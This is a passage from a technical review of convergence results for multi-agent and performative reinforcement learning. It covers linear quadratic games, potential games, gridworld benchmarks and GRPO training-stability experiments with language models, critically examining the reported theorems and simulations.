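| 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 0.337 | 0.030 | 0.404 | 0.036 |
| 0.030 | 0.337 | 0.036 | 0.404 |

At the symmetric equilibrium, each controller's own second derivative is 12 and the cross derivatives are 16, so the eigenvalues are 28 and −4. In fact, every simultaneous gradient step multiplies the difference k₁ − k₂ by exactly

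1 + 2η(1.2c − 1)/(1 − c²)².

At the symmetric equilibrium this is about 1 + 4η. If controller 1 does slightly more than its share, controller 2 faces a calmer system and does less, which leaves more for controller 1 to do. With small steps, the pair ends up at one of the lopsided equilibria, where one controller provides nearly all the control and the total cost is 30% higher.

Mazumdar and colleagues prove in general that learners who start at random near a saddle equilibrium almost surely do not converge to it. An equilibrium is a saddle if Dω has some eigenvalues with negative real parts and the rest with positive ones. The starting points that lead to a saddle lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of policies, so they have zero volume and a random start misses them with probability 1. Mazumdar and colleagues also show that the update is smooth and invertible for small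 steps, so the points that reach this surface later have zero volume too.

Their statement allows each player a different step size, but the proof works only when the step sizes are equal. When they differ, the relevant eigenvalues are those of Dω with each player's rows multiplied by that player's step size. In some games with three or more parameters, an equilibrium repels the learners when they learn equally fast but attracts them when one learns much faster than the other.

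The theorem also does not determine where the learners go instead. In the two-controller game, they reach another equilibrium. They cannot cycle in this game under gradient flow, because the Bendixson–Dulac criterion, a standard test for flows in the plane, rules out closed paths.

### The search for counterexamples

To find out how common saddle equilibria are, Mazumdar and colleagues generated two-player games with two state variables, which gave each player two parameters. Player 1 put a weight of 0.01 on the first state variable and 1 on the second, while player 2 put 1 on the first and q on the second. For each choice of q, of the penalty r on player 2's action, and of a number b describing how that action enters the dynamics, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries between 0 and 1. They found an equilibrium of each game numerically and computed the eigenvalues there.

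The share of games with a saddle equilibrium ranged from 0% to 25% depending on the setting, and was highest at r ≈ 0.35, b = 0 and q = 0.01. The paper reports no such games for b between −0.5 and 0.5 with q = 0.01 and r = 0.1, but it also reports a share of at least 5% for every q and r tested at b = 0, which contradicts this. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference, since 1,000 draws at a true rate of 5% would essentially never produce zero cases. The percentages describe this family of random games, and nobody knows how closely real control problems resemble it.

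They then ran policy gradient in two of the games, with a step size of 0.05 and starting points within 0.25 of the equilibrium. In both games the players moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a limit cycle, and different starting points led to the same cycle. The parameters' average over time was not the equilibrium, whereas in the xy example the average over a circle is exactly the equilibrium.

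The eigenvalues show that large steps did not cause the instability. In one game, the unstable pair was −0.01 ± 0.08i. At a step size of 0.05, each update multiplies a deviation by about 1.0005. If the real part were zero, the factor would be only 1.000008. Nearly all of the growth therefore comes from the negative real part, and smaller steps would not remove it.

The starting states may have contributed. The state began at (1, 1) or (1, 1.1), so its mean square was about 1,800 times as large in one direction as in the other. This distribution does not affect the equilibria as long as it covers every direction, but it does affect the Jacobian, because Σ multiplies every gradient.

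Mazumdar and colleagues thus proved that learners avoid saddle equilibria. They found the limit cycles and the frequency of saddles in their games by computation. The suggestion that the learners had no other equilibrium to find also rests on computation, and Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023) note in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...* that it is unclear whether these games have a unique equilibrium.

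### Zero-sum games, finite horizons and penalties

In a zero-sum game, the effect of player 2's parameters on player 1's gradient is equal and opposite to the effect of player 1's parameters on player 2's gradient. These cross terms cancel when we average Dω with its transpose, which leaves only each player's own second derivatives. If those are strictly positive, every eigenvalue of Dω has a positive real part, and the equilibrium attracts learners who take small steps. In the xy example the second derivatives are zero, so the learners circle. The theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues does not cover zero-sum games, because Q₁ and Q₂ = −Q₁ cannot both be positive definite. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (2019) proves global convergence, but for a method that projects the policies onto a safe set and nests one player's updates inside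 the other's.

Hambly and colleagues keep simultaneous updates and general costs, but their game ends after T steps, each player has a separate matrix K for every time step, and random noise disturbs the state. They assume that the equilibrium is unique and prove that, if the noise is large enough, the natural policy gradient converges to it at a geometric rate from any starting point. They suggest that noise smooths the cost and helps players escape the traps that Mazumdar and colleagues found.

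That explanation cannot be right for exact natural gradients. The gradient at time t is 2(R_i K_i − B_iᵀP_i Ā)Σₜ, where Σₜ is the average of zzᵀ at that time, and the natural gradient divides by Σₜ. The matrix P_i does not depend on the noise, so the update does not either. Two games that differ only in their noise therefore produce the same sequence of policies if Σₜ is invertible. Noise still matters for the ordinary gradient, to which Hambly and colleagues extend their theorem, and for estimates from data. In one of their experiments, the natural gradient converged with less noise than the theorem requires, as this argument suggests.

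The finite horizon contributes more to convergence. The natural gradient for the last decision depends only on the players' last policies, so these can converge first, then the ones before them, and so on back to the start. In a finite version of the two-controller game, with a separate k for each time step, the symmetric equilibrium is the only one, and small natural gradient steps converge to it. With a long horizon, the early values of k approach 0.151, the value that learners with a single k do not converge to.

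*Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games* (2024) studies costs with a relative entropy penalty. It also reports a diagonal dominance condition that is more general than the noise requirement. Conditions of this type require each player's effect on its own gradient to outweigh the effects of the other players.

A penalty can create such dominance. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, reproduced a limit cycle in a linear quadratic game, then penalised each player, with weight ρ, for departing from a fixed guide policy that only has to stabilise the system. They prove that a large enough ρ gives every eigenvalue a positive real part, though it also pulls the resting point towards the guide. In their example ρ = 0.001 was enough, and the players settled close to the true equilibrium. In the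 two-controller game, ρ must exceed 0.39 to offset the eigenvalue of −4, even if the guide is the symmetric equilibrium itself.

### Potential games

A potential game has a single function Φ that changes by the same amount as a player's return whenever that player alone changes its policy. Simultaneous gradient steps are therefore gradient ascent on Φ. Small steps raise Φ every time, so the learners cannot cycle back to an earlier joint policy.

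Potential games can still have saddle equilibria. Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, give an example in which both players pay

(x − 1)²(y + 1)² + (x + 1)²(y − 1)².

At x = y = 0, each learner has a loss of 2 and neither can reduce it alone, so this point is an equilibrium. At (1, 1) and (−1, −1), both losses are 0. Gradient learners that start near (0, 0) move to one of these two points, so in this game both benefit from avoiding an equilibrium.

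In *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, Plank and Zhang (2026) study linear quadratic games in which each player controls only its own state and bases its policy on that state alone. The players interact only through their costs, whereas in the games of Mazumdar and colleagues all players influence and observe a shared state. For example, player i's cost may include w_ij times the squared distance between its state and player j's, as in models of flocking. Plank and Zhang show that if w_ij = w_ji for every pair, the game has an exact potential, and independent policy gradients converge to an equilibrium at a geometric rate.

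If the weights differ, the game is an α-potential game, in which a player's change in cost matches the change in the potential up to an error α. Plank and Zhang prove that a projected version of the method then converges to an approximate equilibrium. The remaining incentive to deviate is at most proportional to

max over i of Σⱼ |w_ij − w_ji|.

With two players and weights of 1 and 0.9, this is 0.1. If one player follows another who ignores it, the weights are 1 and 0, so the value is 1 and the guarantee may be uninformative. The results also require the potential to be convex, which rules out saddles like the one in the previous example.

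### Changing the algorithm instead of the game

Chao and Etesami also ask what can be proved without a potential. Their n-sided PL condition (named after Polyak and Łojasiewicz) applies gradient dominance to each player separately:

‖∇ᵢfᵢ‖² ≥ 2μ(fᵢ − the lowest fᵢ that player i could reach alone),

where fᵢ is player i's cost, ∇ᵢ is the gradient in its own parameters, and μ is a positive constant. The condition makes every stationary point a Nash equilibrium. Linear quadratic games satisfy it if the policies stay bounded and the starting states vary in every direction. Since those games include the counterexamples of Mazumdar and colleagues, the condition cannot guarantee that ordinary gradient descent converges.

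Chao and Etesami therefore change the direction of the step. They add up how much each player could lower its loss by switching to its best response. This total is zero exactly at the equilibria, and near a typical saddle equilibrium it rises in every direction, so descending it leads back to the saddle. Their algorithm updates one random player at a time. It uses the player's own gradient where that already lowers the total fast enough, and otherwise corrects the direction. In a two-player test whose equilibrium was a saddle, it converged from several starts, while ordinary gradient descent that updated the players in random order failed.

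The total shrinks geometrically in two of the algorithm's three cases. In the third, the proof guarantees only that the total does not rise on average, unless the total also satisfies a condition such as gradient dominance. The algorithm also needs every player's cost function and an estimate of every best response. An engineer who wants to compute an equilibrium can supply these, but competing companies that each train on their own data cannot.

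Players can also jump towards the solution of their own control problem instead of taking small gradient steps. Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues (2024), in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, found that such a method converged faster than policy gradients in simulations and depended less on the initial policy. *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (2026) shows that with three or more players, the order of the updates can determine whether an equilibrium attracts them.

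In a simplified case, each of three players offsets 0.8 of any change in the others' combined effort. If all three start one unit too high and respond simultaneously, each moves to 1.6 units too low, and the errors keep growing. If they respond in turn, each using the others' latest choices, the errors die out. With two players who offset 0.8 of each other's changes, the errors die out either way.

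### Environments that respond to every player

In all these games, the rules stay fixed once we count every player's policy as part of the system. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) let the environment itself change in response to the joint policy. For example, competing AI assistants may change the preferences of the users they serve.

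They define a performatively stable equilibrium as a joint policy in which no player could gain by deviating while the environment stays as it is. At a Nash equilibrium in their sense, no player could gain even after the environment responds to the deviation. They assume that each joint policy brings about a potential game, and that the rewards and transition law change by at most ω_r and ω_p per unit change in the joint policy. A stable equilibrium then always exists. They state that deviating from it can gain at most

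δ = (ω_r + γω_p√S/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ)

once the environment has responded, where S is the number of states. This bound omits the size of the deviation, which can be as large as √(2S). With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.001, δ is 0.29 and the corrected bound is 1.3, out of a maximum return of 10.

Their convergence results concern the largest gain available to any player in each round, averaged over rounds. For independent policy gradients, the bound on this average includes a term that never shrinks. With the same figures and two players with four actions each, that term is at least several million. For the natural policy gradient, they state that the average gain goes to zero and that the policies converge to an exact stable equilibrium.

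A one-player game is a counterexample to the natural gradient result as stated. The player plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies its policy, with a reward of 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and γ = 0. The rewards respond smoothly to the policy, and every one-player game is a potential game. The only stable policy is the even mix. But from any other policy that plays all three actions, each natural gradient step lowers the product of the three probabilities, whatever the step size. This product is highest at the even mix, so the policy never converges to it.

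The stated bound depends on the lowest probability with which the player ever plays its best action, but it fails even when that probability stays well above zero. Suppose the player starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and uses a step size of 0.01. Over 10,000 rounds the policy circles the even mix, and the best action always keeps a probability of at least 0.18. The average gain available per round stays near 0.12, while the theorem's upper bound is 0.06. The policy keeps moving because each step raises the player's return against the current opponent, who then copies the new policy and cancels the improvement.

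Sahitaj and colleagues also analyse a version that penalises small probabilities. In this example, the even mix becomes attracting once the penalty's weight exceeds about 1/72 of the step size. They also prove that repeated retraining converges to an approximately stable equilibrium in the special case where actions do not affect transitions. The proof adapts Mandal and colleagues' single-learner argument, so the same caution applies to its penalty threshold.

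In their simulations, stronger responses from the environment generally slowed convergence. When the environment overrode 15% of the players' actions in a game about keeping a safe distance, the policies ended up in a region of stable equilibria and may have kept oscillating inside it. The plots show each run's distance from its own final policies, so they can show whether learning converges but not whether the final policies are good.

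Mandal proves a weaker guarantee for potential games. If a gradient step of size α moves the joint policy by a distance m, it raises the current potential by at least m²/(2α). The environment's response can then lower the potential by at most ε_L·m, where ε_L is the sensitivity of the potential. Because the potential is bounded, the root mean square of m is at most 2αε_L in the long run, though the policies may never stop moving. Mandal concludes that the mixture of all past joint policies is globally stable up to an error proportional to ε_L.

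A mixture can be much more stable than the policies in it. In each round of the rock-paper-scissors example, some deviation would gain about 0.12, but which one varies between rounds, and no fixed deviation would gain more than 0.01 on average over the 10,000 rounds.

Mandal's proof of local stability requires neither a potential nor a limit on sensitivity. If every player runs weighted Hedge on its own action values, the local gap of the mixture shrinks as fast as it does for one learner. The bound depends on the largest number of actions any player has, but not on the number of players. The single-learner proof still works because it holds for any payoffs, including ones that depend on other learners. However, using the mixture requires coordination, because all players must draw their policies from the same past round.

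Global stability is harder with several players, even in a fixed environment. Mandal turns the survival chain into a two-player game in which the second player decides which doors are safe and gains when the first fails. Suppose there are two rooms, a wrong door ends the episode half the time, and the first player picks doors at random. The second player makes the left door safe in both rooms in half of the episodes, and the right door safe in both rooms in the rest. This mixture has a local gap of zero, but the first player survives with probability 0.5625 and could raise this to 0.625 by always going left.

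Unlike the original chain, this game has a globally stable solution. If the second player chooses the safe door independently in each room, the first player survives with probability 0.5625 whatever it does. Mandal's example therefore shows that a mixture can be locally stable without being globally stable, but not that learners in this game must end up with such a mixture.

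## Simulations of environments that respond

Simulations let researchers test a method under conditions that no theorem covers. Most simulations of performative reinforcement learning use one small gridworld, which Mandal and colleagues adapted from earlier work. Basu and colleagues call this gridworld the only benchmark currently available for such algorithms.

### The shared gridworld

An actor moves one cell at a time from a start cell towards a goal. The principal, which is the learner, picks one of four directions. One or more followers can override that choice, by majority vote if there are several. The penalty per visit is 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for a slightly worse kind, and 0.5 for a hazard. A follower also receives a penalty of 0.05 whenever it intervenes.

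Each follower plans with an altered map. In the version that Rank and colleagues use, each cell keeps its type with probability 0.7 and otherwise gets a random type, which may be the old one, so about one cell in five differs. The principal and the follower therefore plan with different hazard locations. After each deployment, the simulation computes the value Q of each of the follower's options under the principal's new policy. The follower then picks an option with probability proportional to exp(βQ), and this reaction changes the principal's transition law.

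The parameter β sets how sharply the follower reacts. Suppose that the principal heads with probability p for a cell the follower considers a hazard, and otherwise for an ordinary cell. Counting only the next step, the follower expects to lose 0.01 + 0.49p if it does nothing and 0.06 if it overrides with a safe direction. The two losses are equal when p is about 0.10. Raising p by one percentage point multiplies the odds of overriding by 1.05 at β = 10 and by 2.7 at β = 200. The response is continuous in both cases, but at β = 200 it is close to a jump.

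### Where retraining settles

Mandal and colleagues simulated 1,000 rounds of repeated retraining with γ = 0.9, giving the principal exact knowledge of each new environment. With the penalty weight λ at 1, retraining converged when the response was smooth enough, but not at β = 200. At β = 10, it converged only if λ was large enough, and faster as λ increased.

The followers' rule suggests how retraining could fail at a high β. If the principal's shortest route crosses a supposed hazard, the follower overrides it there, and retraining may switch the principal to a detour. The follower then has no reason to intervene, so the short route appears unobstructed again and the next round of retraining switches the principal back. A smoother follower would still intervene sometimes, which would dampen the alternation.

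The theorem for retraining is far more conservative than these results. On an 8×8 grid with one follower and β = 10, a rough calculation gives a transition sensitivity of about 1 in a state that the principal visits about once, and higher values in states that it seldom visits. At a sensitivity of 1, the theorem as printed would require λ to be about 20 billion. With λ = 1, it would guarantee convergence only for β below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, where the follower practically ignores costs and acts at random.

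Part of this gap comes from loose bounds, but part may come from the gridworld being an easy case. The theorem also has to cover harder cases, such as the news app.

A λ of 1 also imposes a substantial penalty. Four discounted visits to the same state with the same action incur a penalty of 8, while a policy that spent an entire run on hazards would lose 5. The settled policies are therefore stable for an objective in which spreading out visits can matter more than avoiding hazards.

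### Step sizes and limited data

Mandal and colleagues also tested a principal that takes one gradient step on its occupancy measure per round. It converged when the step size η was at most of order 1/λ, and did so fastest when η was near 1/λ. They report that it diverged when η was large. The entries of an occupancy measure add up to 10 at γ = 0.9, so the measure cannot grow without bound, and "diverged" must mean that it kept changing.

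The same pattern would appear if the followers never reacted. In a fixed environment, away from the edges of the feasible set, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The learner reaches the solution in one step at η = 1/λ and can fail to converge once η exceeds 2/λ. A run with the followers' policy frozen would show how much of the failure comes from their response.

The theorem for gradient steps assumes η = 1/λ, so it does not cover the successful runs with smaller steps. On an 8×8 grid, it also requires λ to be at least 128, however little the environment responds, and the transition sensitivity to be below about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

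Mandal and colleagues also ran simulations in which the principal knew the new environment only from a batch of trajectories of up to 100 steps. They compared two ways of using the data over 20 random seeds. The direct method solved the retraining problem from the samples, using the Lagrange multipliers for states from the proof. The other method first estimated the transition probabilities and rewards, then solved the problem as if the estimates were exact. Both came closer to the stable point with more data, and the direct method did better with 500 or 1,000 trajectories. A thousand trajectories contain at most 100,000 transitions, whereas the bound for a much smaller problem with 10 states required more than 240 billion samples per round.

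### Followers that adapt gradually

Rank and colleagues slowed the follower down. In each round, its policy is w times its new response plus 1 − w times its previous policy, and it starts by never intervening. If the principal's policy stays the same for three rounds, the follower covers 88% of the distance to its full response at w = 0.5 and 39% at w = 0.15. (One sentence in their paper describes a small w as the strong response, which contradicts the formula.)

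They compared ordinary, delayed and mixed delayed retraining over about 12,000 deployments and 20 trials, with 1,000 trajectories per round. Both delayed schemes kept each policy for three rounds, so they updated it only a third as often as ordinary retraining. Mixed delayed retraining still settled fastest at both w = 0.5 and w = 0.15. How quickly it settled hardly changed when they varied the number of rounds per policy or the weight on recent data.

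Mixed retraining also performed best at w = 0.85 and 0.95, where the environment has almost no memory and Rank and colleagues had expected ordinary retraining to have the advantage. They attribute the result to mixed retraining's larger batches, which with their settings contain about 2,700 trajectories per update, compared with 1,000 for the other schemes. The experiment therefore varies batch size as well as schedule. Giving ordinary retraining three rounds' worth of data per update would separate the two effects.

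Rank and colleagues measured speed by each run's distance from the average of its last ten occupancy measures. A run can reach a poor endpoint quickly, so they also checked returns, which ended up close together for all three schemes. This weakens the statement in their introduction that mixed retraining also finds better solutions.

Similar returns are unsurprising if the principal has little control. The printed formula for the follower's response omits β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. With that value, if we count only the next step, a follower that has fully responded overrides the principal nearly four times in five, and the hazards only weakly affect which direction it chooses.

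They used λ = 0.1. If the hidden constant is 1, their theorem for ordinary retraining would require λ to be more than 300 million on an 8×8 grid.

### Returns that the printed costs do not allow

Basu and colleagues used the gridworld to compare PePG, which follows the full gradient, with methods that aim for stability. They used an 8×8 grid with one follower that responded immediately, and set γ = 0.9, with 20 seeds and 1,000 iterations of 100 trajectories each.

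| Method | Return reached | Change in occupancy measure per iteration | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PePG | About 18 | About 10⁻² | 11.7 |
| PePG with entropy bonus | About 11 | About 10⁻² | 10.6 |
| Mixed delayed retraining | Little improvement | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², with occasional drops to about 10⁻¹⁴ | 24.3 |
| Retraining from samples | Near 0 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ | 13.0 |

PePG's reported returns are far higher than those of the other methods, but they conflict with the printed description of the environment, in which every cell has a cost and so no policy can have a return above 0. A return of 18 at γ = 0.9 would require an average reward of 1.8 per step. The entropy bonus cannot explain the positive returns, since the version without it scored highest. Rewards that rise with the policy's scores, as in the model that Basu and colleagues analyse in their theorem, could produce such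 returns, but their description of the experiment does not mention them.

The scale also makes the other methods' scores hard to interpret. Under the printed costs, a principal that spent the whole run on hazards would have a return of −5, and a perfect one would have a return just below 0. Both would look close to zero on a plot that extends to 50. Readers therefore cannot judge from this comparison how good the retrained policies were without knowing which rewards the code used.

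The figure of 10⁻¹⁴ for retraining is also doubtful evidence of stability, because changes that small are typical of rounding error. Retraining on 100 new trajectories per round should change the policy slightly each time, as it did in Mandal and colleagues' runs, which reached only a neighbourhood of the stable point. The policy in Basu and colleagues' comparison seems to have stopped responding to the data, which they report as stability.

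The methods also differed in their goals and in how much they were tuned. For the retraining methods, Basu and colleagues kept λ at 0.1, the value from the earlier experiments. For PePG, they tried four entropy weights and three learning rates over 100 iterations. Among the entropy weights, 2 gave the best return, about 0.05, while smaller weights gave between −0.01 and 0. A learning rate of 0.5 reached a return of about 4, with much more variation between seeds, and they used 0.1 in the main comparison. Mixed retraining was designed for environments that respond gradually, so an immediate response removes one of its main advantages. Basu and colleagues defend using an immediate response as the harder test.

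PePG needs derivatives of the response, which in the gridworld would have to pass through the follower's planning problem. Basu and colleagues do not explain how they obtained these derivatives, so it is unclear how much information about the follower PePG was given that the other methods had to learn from data.

### What PePG's continued movement means

PePG's occupancy measure was still changing by about 0.01 per iteration at the end of training. Basu and colleagues describe this as "persistent exploration without convergence" and consider it an advantage over methods that settle too early.

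Their definition makes the entries of an occupancy measure add up to one, so two measures are at most 1.41 apart. A thousand changes of 0.01 add up to a path of length 10, so much of the movement must have cancelled out. Sampling noise around a resting point and a limit cycle like those in linear quadratic games would both do this. The reported returns kept rising during training, so the policy may also have been drifting slowly in one direction.

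The distance between policies 10, 100 or 500 iterations apart could distinguish noise around a fixed point from a drift or a cycle, which the distance between successive policies cannot do. As the gap between iterations widens, the distance would level off quickly for noise, keep growing for a drift, and rise and fall for a cycle. Using 10,000 trajectories per iteration instead of 100 would also help, because it would reduce sampling noise about tenfold without removing a cycle in the average motion.

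PePG's convergence theorem covers only the best policy reached during training, so this movement does not contradict it. An engineer who deploys the last policy would still need to know how much the return varies during training.

### A start where every gradient is zero

Chen and Huang ran their test outside the gridworld, in the four-action problem where retraining never left the uniform policy. Each action's reward is its own probability π(a|s), and the transition law is

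P(s'|s,a) ∝ 1 + π(a|s) + π(a|s').

No next state can be more than twice as likely as another. More importantly, how the transition law responds doesn't affect which policy is best. The expected reward in a state depends only on the policy in that state, and the best value is the same in every state, so it doesn't matter where the agent goes next.

With γ = 0.95, the uniform policy has a return of 5. With their entropy weight of 0.5, the best regularised policy plays one action about 92% of the time in each state and has a return of about 17, excluding the entropy bonus. Including the bonus, the returns are 18.9 for the uniform policy and 20.6 for the best regularised policy. Retraining therefore stays at a stable policy with less than a third of the available return, excluding the bonus.

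The uniform start also makes the test a poor comparison of gradients. By symmetry, the full gradient is zero there too, so a learner that followed it exactly would never move. The method of Chen and Huang leaves the uniform policy because it always steps towards the action with the largest estimated gradient, even if the estimates differ only by numerical noise. Once one action is slightly more likely than the rest, the full gradient points towards it, and the policy keeps moving that way. Starting all methods from several random policies would show how much of the advantage comes from the full gradient and how much from the forced first step.

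### The loan-approval simulation

Basu and colleagues give an even simpler example, in which a bank makes loans. Applicants' credit scores follow a bell curve whose mean, μ, responds gradually to the approval rate. The bank approves most applicants who score above a threshold θ. It gains R when a borrower repays and loses L when one defaults.

Basu and colleagues compared the best threshold for the original population with the best threshold once the population has responded. Over 20 runs, with μ moving halfway to its new level in each round, the two thresholds earned different average profits. This illustrates the profit lost by ignoring the response, but not the profit lost by retraining. The first bank optimises for the original μ and never updates its threshold, whereas a bank that retrained would use data from the new population and might end up at a different threshold. Simulating that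 bank too would separate the profit lost to outdated data from the profit lost by settling at a stable policy.

### A more informative test

None of the gridworld comparisons includes an ordinary policy gradient method. PePG without its two response terms would be the natural baseline, because any difference from full PePG would come from those terms. Running both with the follower frozen would also show how much of any instability comes from sampling noise or large steps.

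The simulations need more varied responses. In the gridworld, the response always comes from a follower with a faulty map, and the experiments change only the response's sharpness and speed. Its direction mattered at least as much in the traffic and music examples. A test could include followers who come to prefer whatever route the principal uses, followers who avoid it, and followers who leave permanently when overruled too often. Methods that need a model of the response should also be tested in cases where that model is wrong.

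At least one version should be small enough to solve completely. If the principal had only two uncertain choices, a researcher could compute the return of every policy on a fine grid after the follower responds, then mark the stable and optimal policies on a map. Plotting each method's path from many starting points over the same number of deployments would show whether the method settles, cycles or stops at a poor policy.

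## Training runs with neural networks and language models

Training runs with language models allow a control that the gridworld studies lacked: engineers can freeze whatever responds to the policy and train again. In these runs, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the transition law just appends that token. If a fixed program checks the final answer, the rewards are fixed too. Other parts of a run may still depend on the policy:

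| Part of the run | What depends on the policy | Do the transition law or rewards change? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | Which states and actions the data contain | No |
| Answers from an older copy of the model | The mismatch between the data and the current policy | No |
| Problems chosen by current difficulty | The distribution of starting states | No |
| Majority vote among the model's own answers | The reward for each answer | Rewards |
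| Judge or reward model trained alongside | The reward for each answer | Rewards |
| Opponent in self-play | The opponent's replies | Transition law, and often rewards |

Choosing problems by difficulty is a borderline case. It does not change the transition law or the rewards, but it makes the distribution of starting states depend on θ, and the policy gradient theorem assumes that this distribution is independent of θ. It also makes the reward curve hard to interpret. If the trainer always picks problems that the model solves half the time, the average reward stays near 0.5 however much the model improves.

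### How GRPO scores answers

Most of the runs below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model samples G answers to each prompt, and the trainer scores each answer against the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

GRPO then raises or lowers the log-probability of each answer in proportion to Aᵢ. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, their advantages are 0 and the policy learns nothing from those rewards. Most versions add a penalty for moving far from a reference policy, usually the model before training. They also clip the update, which removes the incentive to raise or lower a token's probability further once it has moved about 20% from its old value.

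When rewards are right-or-wrong, answers are sampled from the current policy and there is no penalty, the average update for a prompt is the gradient of its success rate, multiplied by a positive factor that depends only on that rate. Small steps along this exact average therefore increase a fixed function and cannot cycle. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a version of GRPO that also divides by each answer's length. They note that its average update need not be the gradient of any fixed objective, so cycles are possible in principle even when the policy does not change the dynamics it is trained on.

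### Delay as a loss of damping

Generating answers is slow, so engineers often let an older copy of the model do it while training continues. The learner then acts on lagged feedback, as the navigation app did when traffic trailed its advice. Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, reduce this situation to one number, e, the gap between the expected reward and the level at which it settles. They approximate its motion by a damped spring:

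M·e″ + C·e′ + K·e = noise, with C = (1 − μ − Kητ)/η.

K measures how strongly learning pulls the reward back to its resting level, η is the learning rate, and τ is the delay in updates. The momentum μ is the share of each step that the optimiser repeats in the next. M is the inertia, which comes from momentum and delay. A larger group reduces the noise but does not change the average path.

Delay reduces the damping C because the learner keeps updating in the same direction after the reward has passed its resting level. The damping becomes negative when Kητ exceeds 1 − μ, so a momentum of 0.9 lowers the limit on Kητ to a tenth of its value without momentum. With no momentum and a delay of one update, the formula gives the same limit as the traffic calculation. For long delays the formula is too strict, because the delayed linear update stays stable until Kητ reaches about 1.57(1 − μ).

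Ghosh and colleagues tested the prediction on a softmax policy with one prompt and eight possible answers. With short delays, the expected reward approached its resting level smoothly. With longer delays it overshot that level, and with still longer delays it oscillated around it. It never diverged, because an average of bounded rewards is bounded. The boundary between smooth and oscillating runs was near the predicted threshold in part of the range tested. This match is weak evidence for the threshold itself, because a delayed system starts to oscillate before its damping reaches zero.

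The language-model runs did not reach the threshold. They covered three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with groups of 4 and 16 and two seeds each. The gradient norms stayed bounded, and the largest ratio between a new and an old probability settled between 2.3 and 2.9. Entropy fell in every run while the distance from the reference policy grew, most of all in the 7-billion-parameter model. The policies were therefore concentrating on fewer answers, which can happen without oscillation.

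The spring model fitted the training rewards well, with R² of at least 0.91. But the fitted curve is for critical damping, while Ghosh and colleagues classify these runs as strongly overdamped, a case where their model predicts almost no slow start. The slow start in the data may have another cause, such as too few correct answers to learn from early on.

### Collapse on stale data

Song and colleagues pushed Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters past a stability limit while training them on competition maths problems. They copied the current weights to the answer generator only every S updates, and tested S = 8, 16 and 32 with each of four learning rates η. Every run with Sη of at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ stayed stable, and every run with Sη of at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed, with an abrupt drop in training reward.

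The clearest comparison is at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, where training was stable at S = 8 and collapsed at S = 16. The problems and the answer checker were the same at both intervals and did not respond to the policy, so the longer delay caused the collapse. At learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and above, training collapsed at every interval. The sweep has no runs with fresh answers at every update, so those learning rates might have been too high even without delay.

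The learning rate determined when the unstable runs collapsed. The Llama runs failed after 32 updates at 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, regardless of the interval. These times are rounded up to the next time the weights were copied, so the agreement is less exact than it looks. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. To check that their stable runs were not just slow to collapse, Song and colleagues trained the larger Llama model at S = 32 with learning rates of 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁸ for about 1,400 updates, and none of these runs collapsed.

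Both papers place the stability limit on the product of delay and learning rate. The spring model predicts swings around a resting point, whereas Song and colleagues attribute collapse to a steady drift in one direction. Successive gradients in their failing runs did become more alike shortly before the collapse.

Clipping should limit the damage from stale data, but only if the software compares the learner's probabilities with those of the model that generated the data. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, using answers generated by a copy of the model that was refreshed every 96 updates. With clipping, accuracy peaked at 73–74% and then fell to between 10% and 28% in three runs. The code had compared the learner's probabilities with the learner's own recomputed probabilities instead of the older copy's, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping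 had no effect. When Pan then weighted each token by the ratio of the learner's probability to the older copy's, capped at 2, accuracy ended between 76% and 79%.

In a second training system, the same correction seemed to fail, with rewards falling to zero in all four runs. A bug had made the first 33 updates reuse a single batch. When every update got a new batch, accuracy reached 67–68%. The surrounding code caused both collapses, although on a reward curve they look like failures of a method.

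Short delays may do very little harm. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system with delays of a few updates, reports that fresh answers were correct 58.9% of the time and answers one update old 55.6%. But harder problems take longer to answer, so their answers are more often stale, and the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty.

### Rewards from the model's own votes

When correct answers are unavailable, a trainer can reward each answer that agrees with the majority of the model's own samples, which makes the reward function depend on the policy. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared this with rewarding correct answers, using the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and about 17,000 maths problems. With the majority reward, accuracy initially rose about as fast as with correct labels, then fell while the reward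 kept rising.

Training eventually failed at nearly all tested settings of the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers and the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Combining the most stable settings only postponed collapse to about 1,000 updates. The number of training problems mattered more. Over 600 updates, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more.

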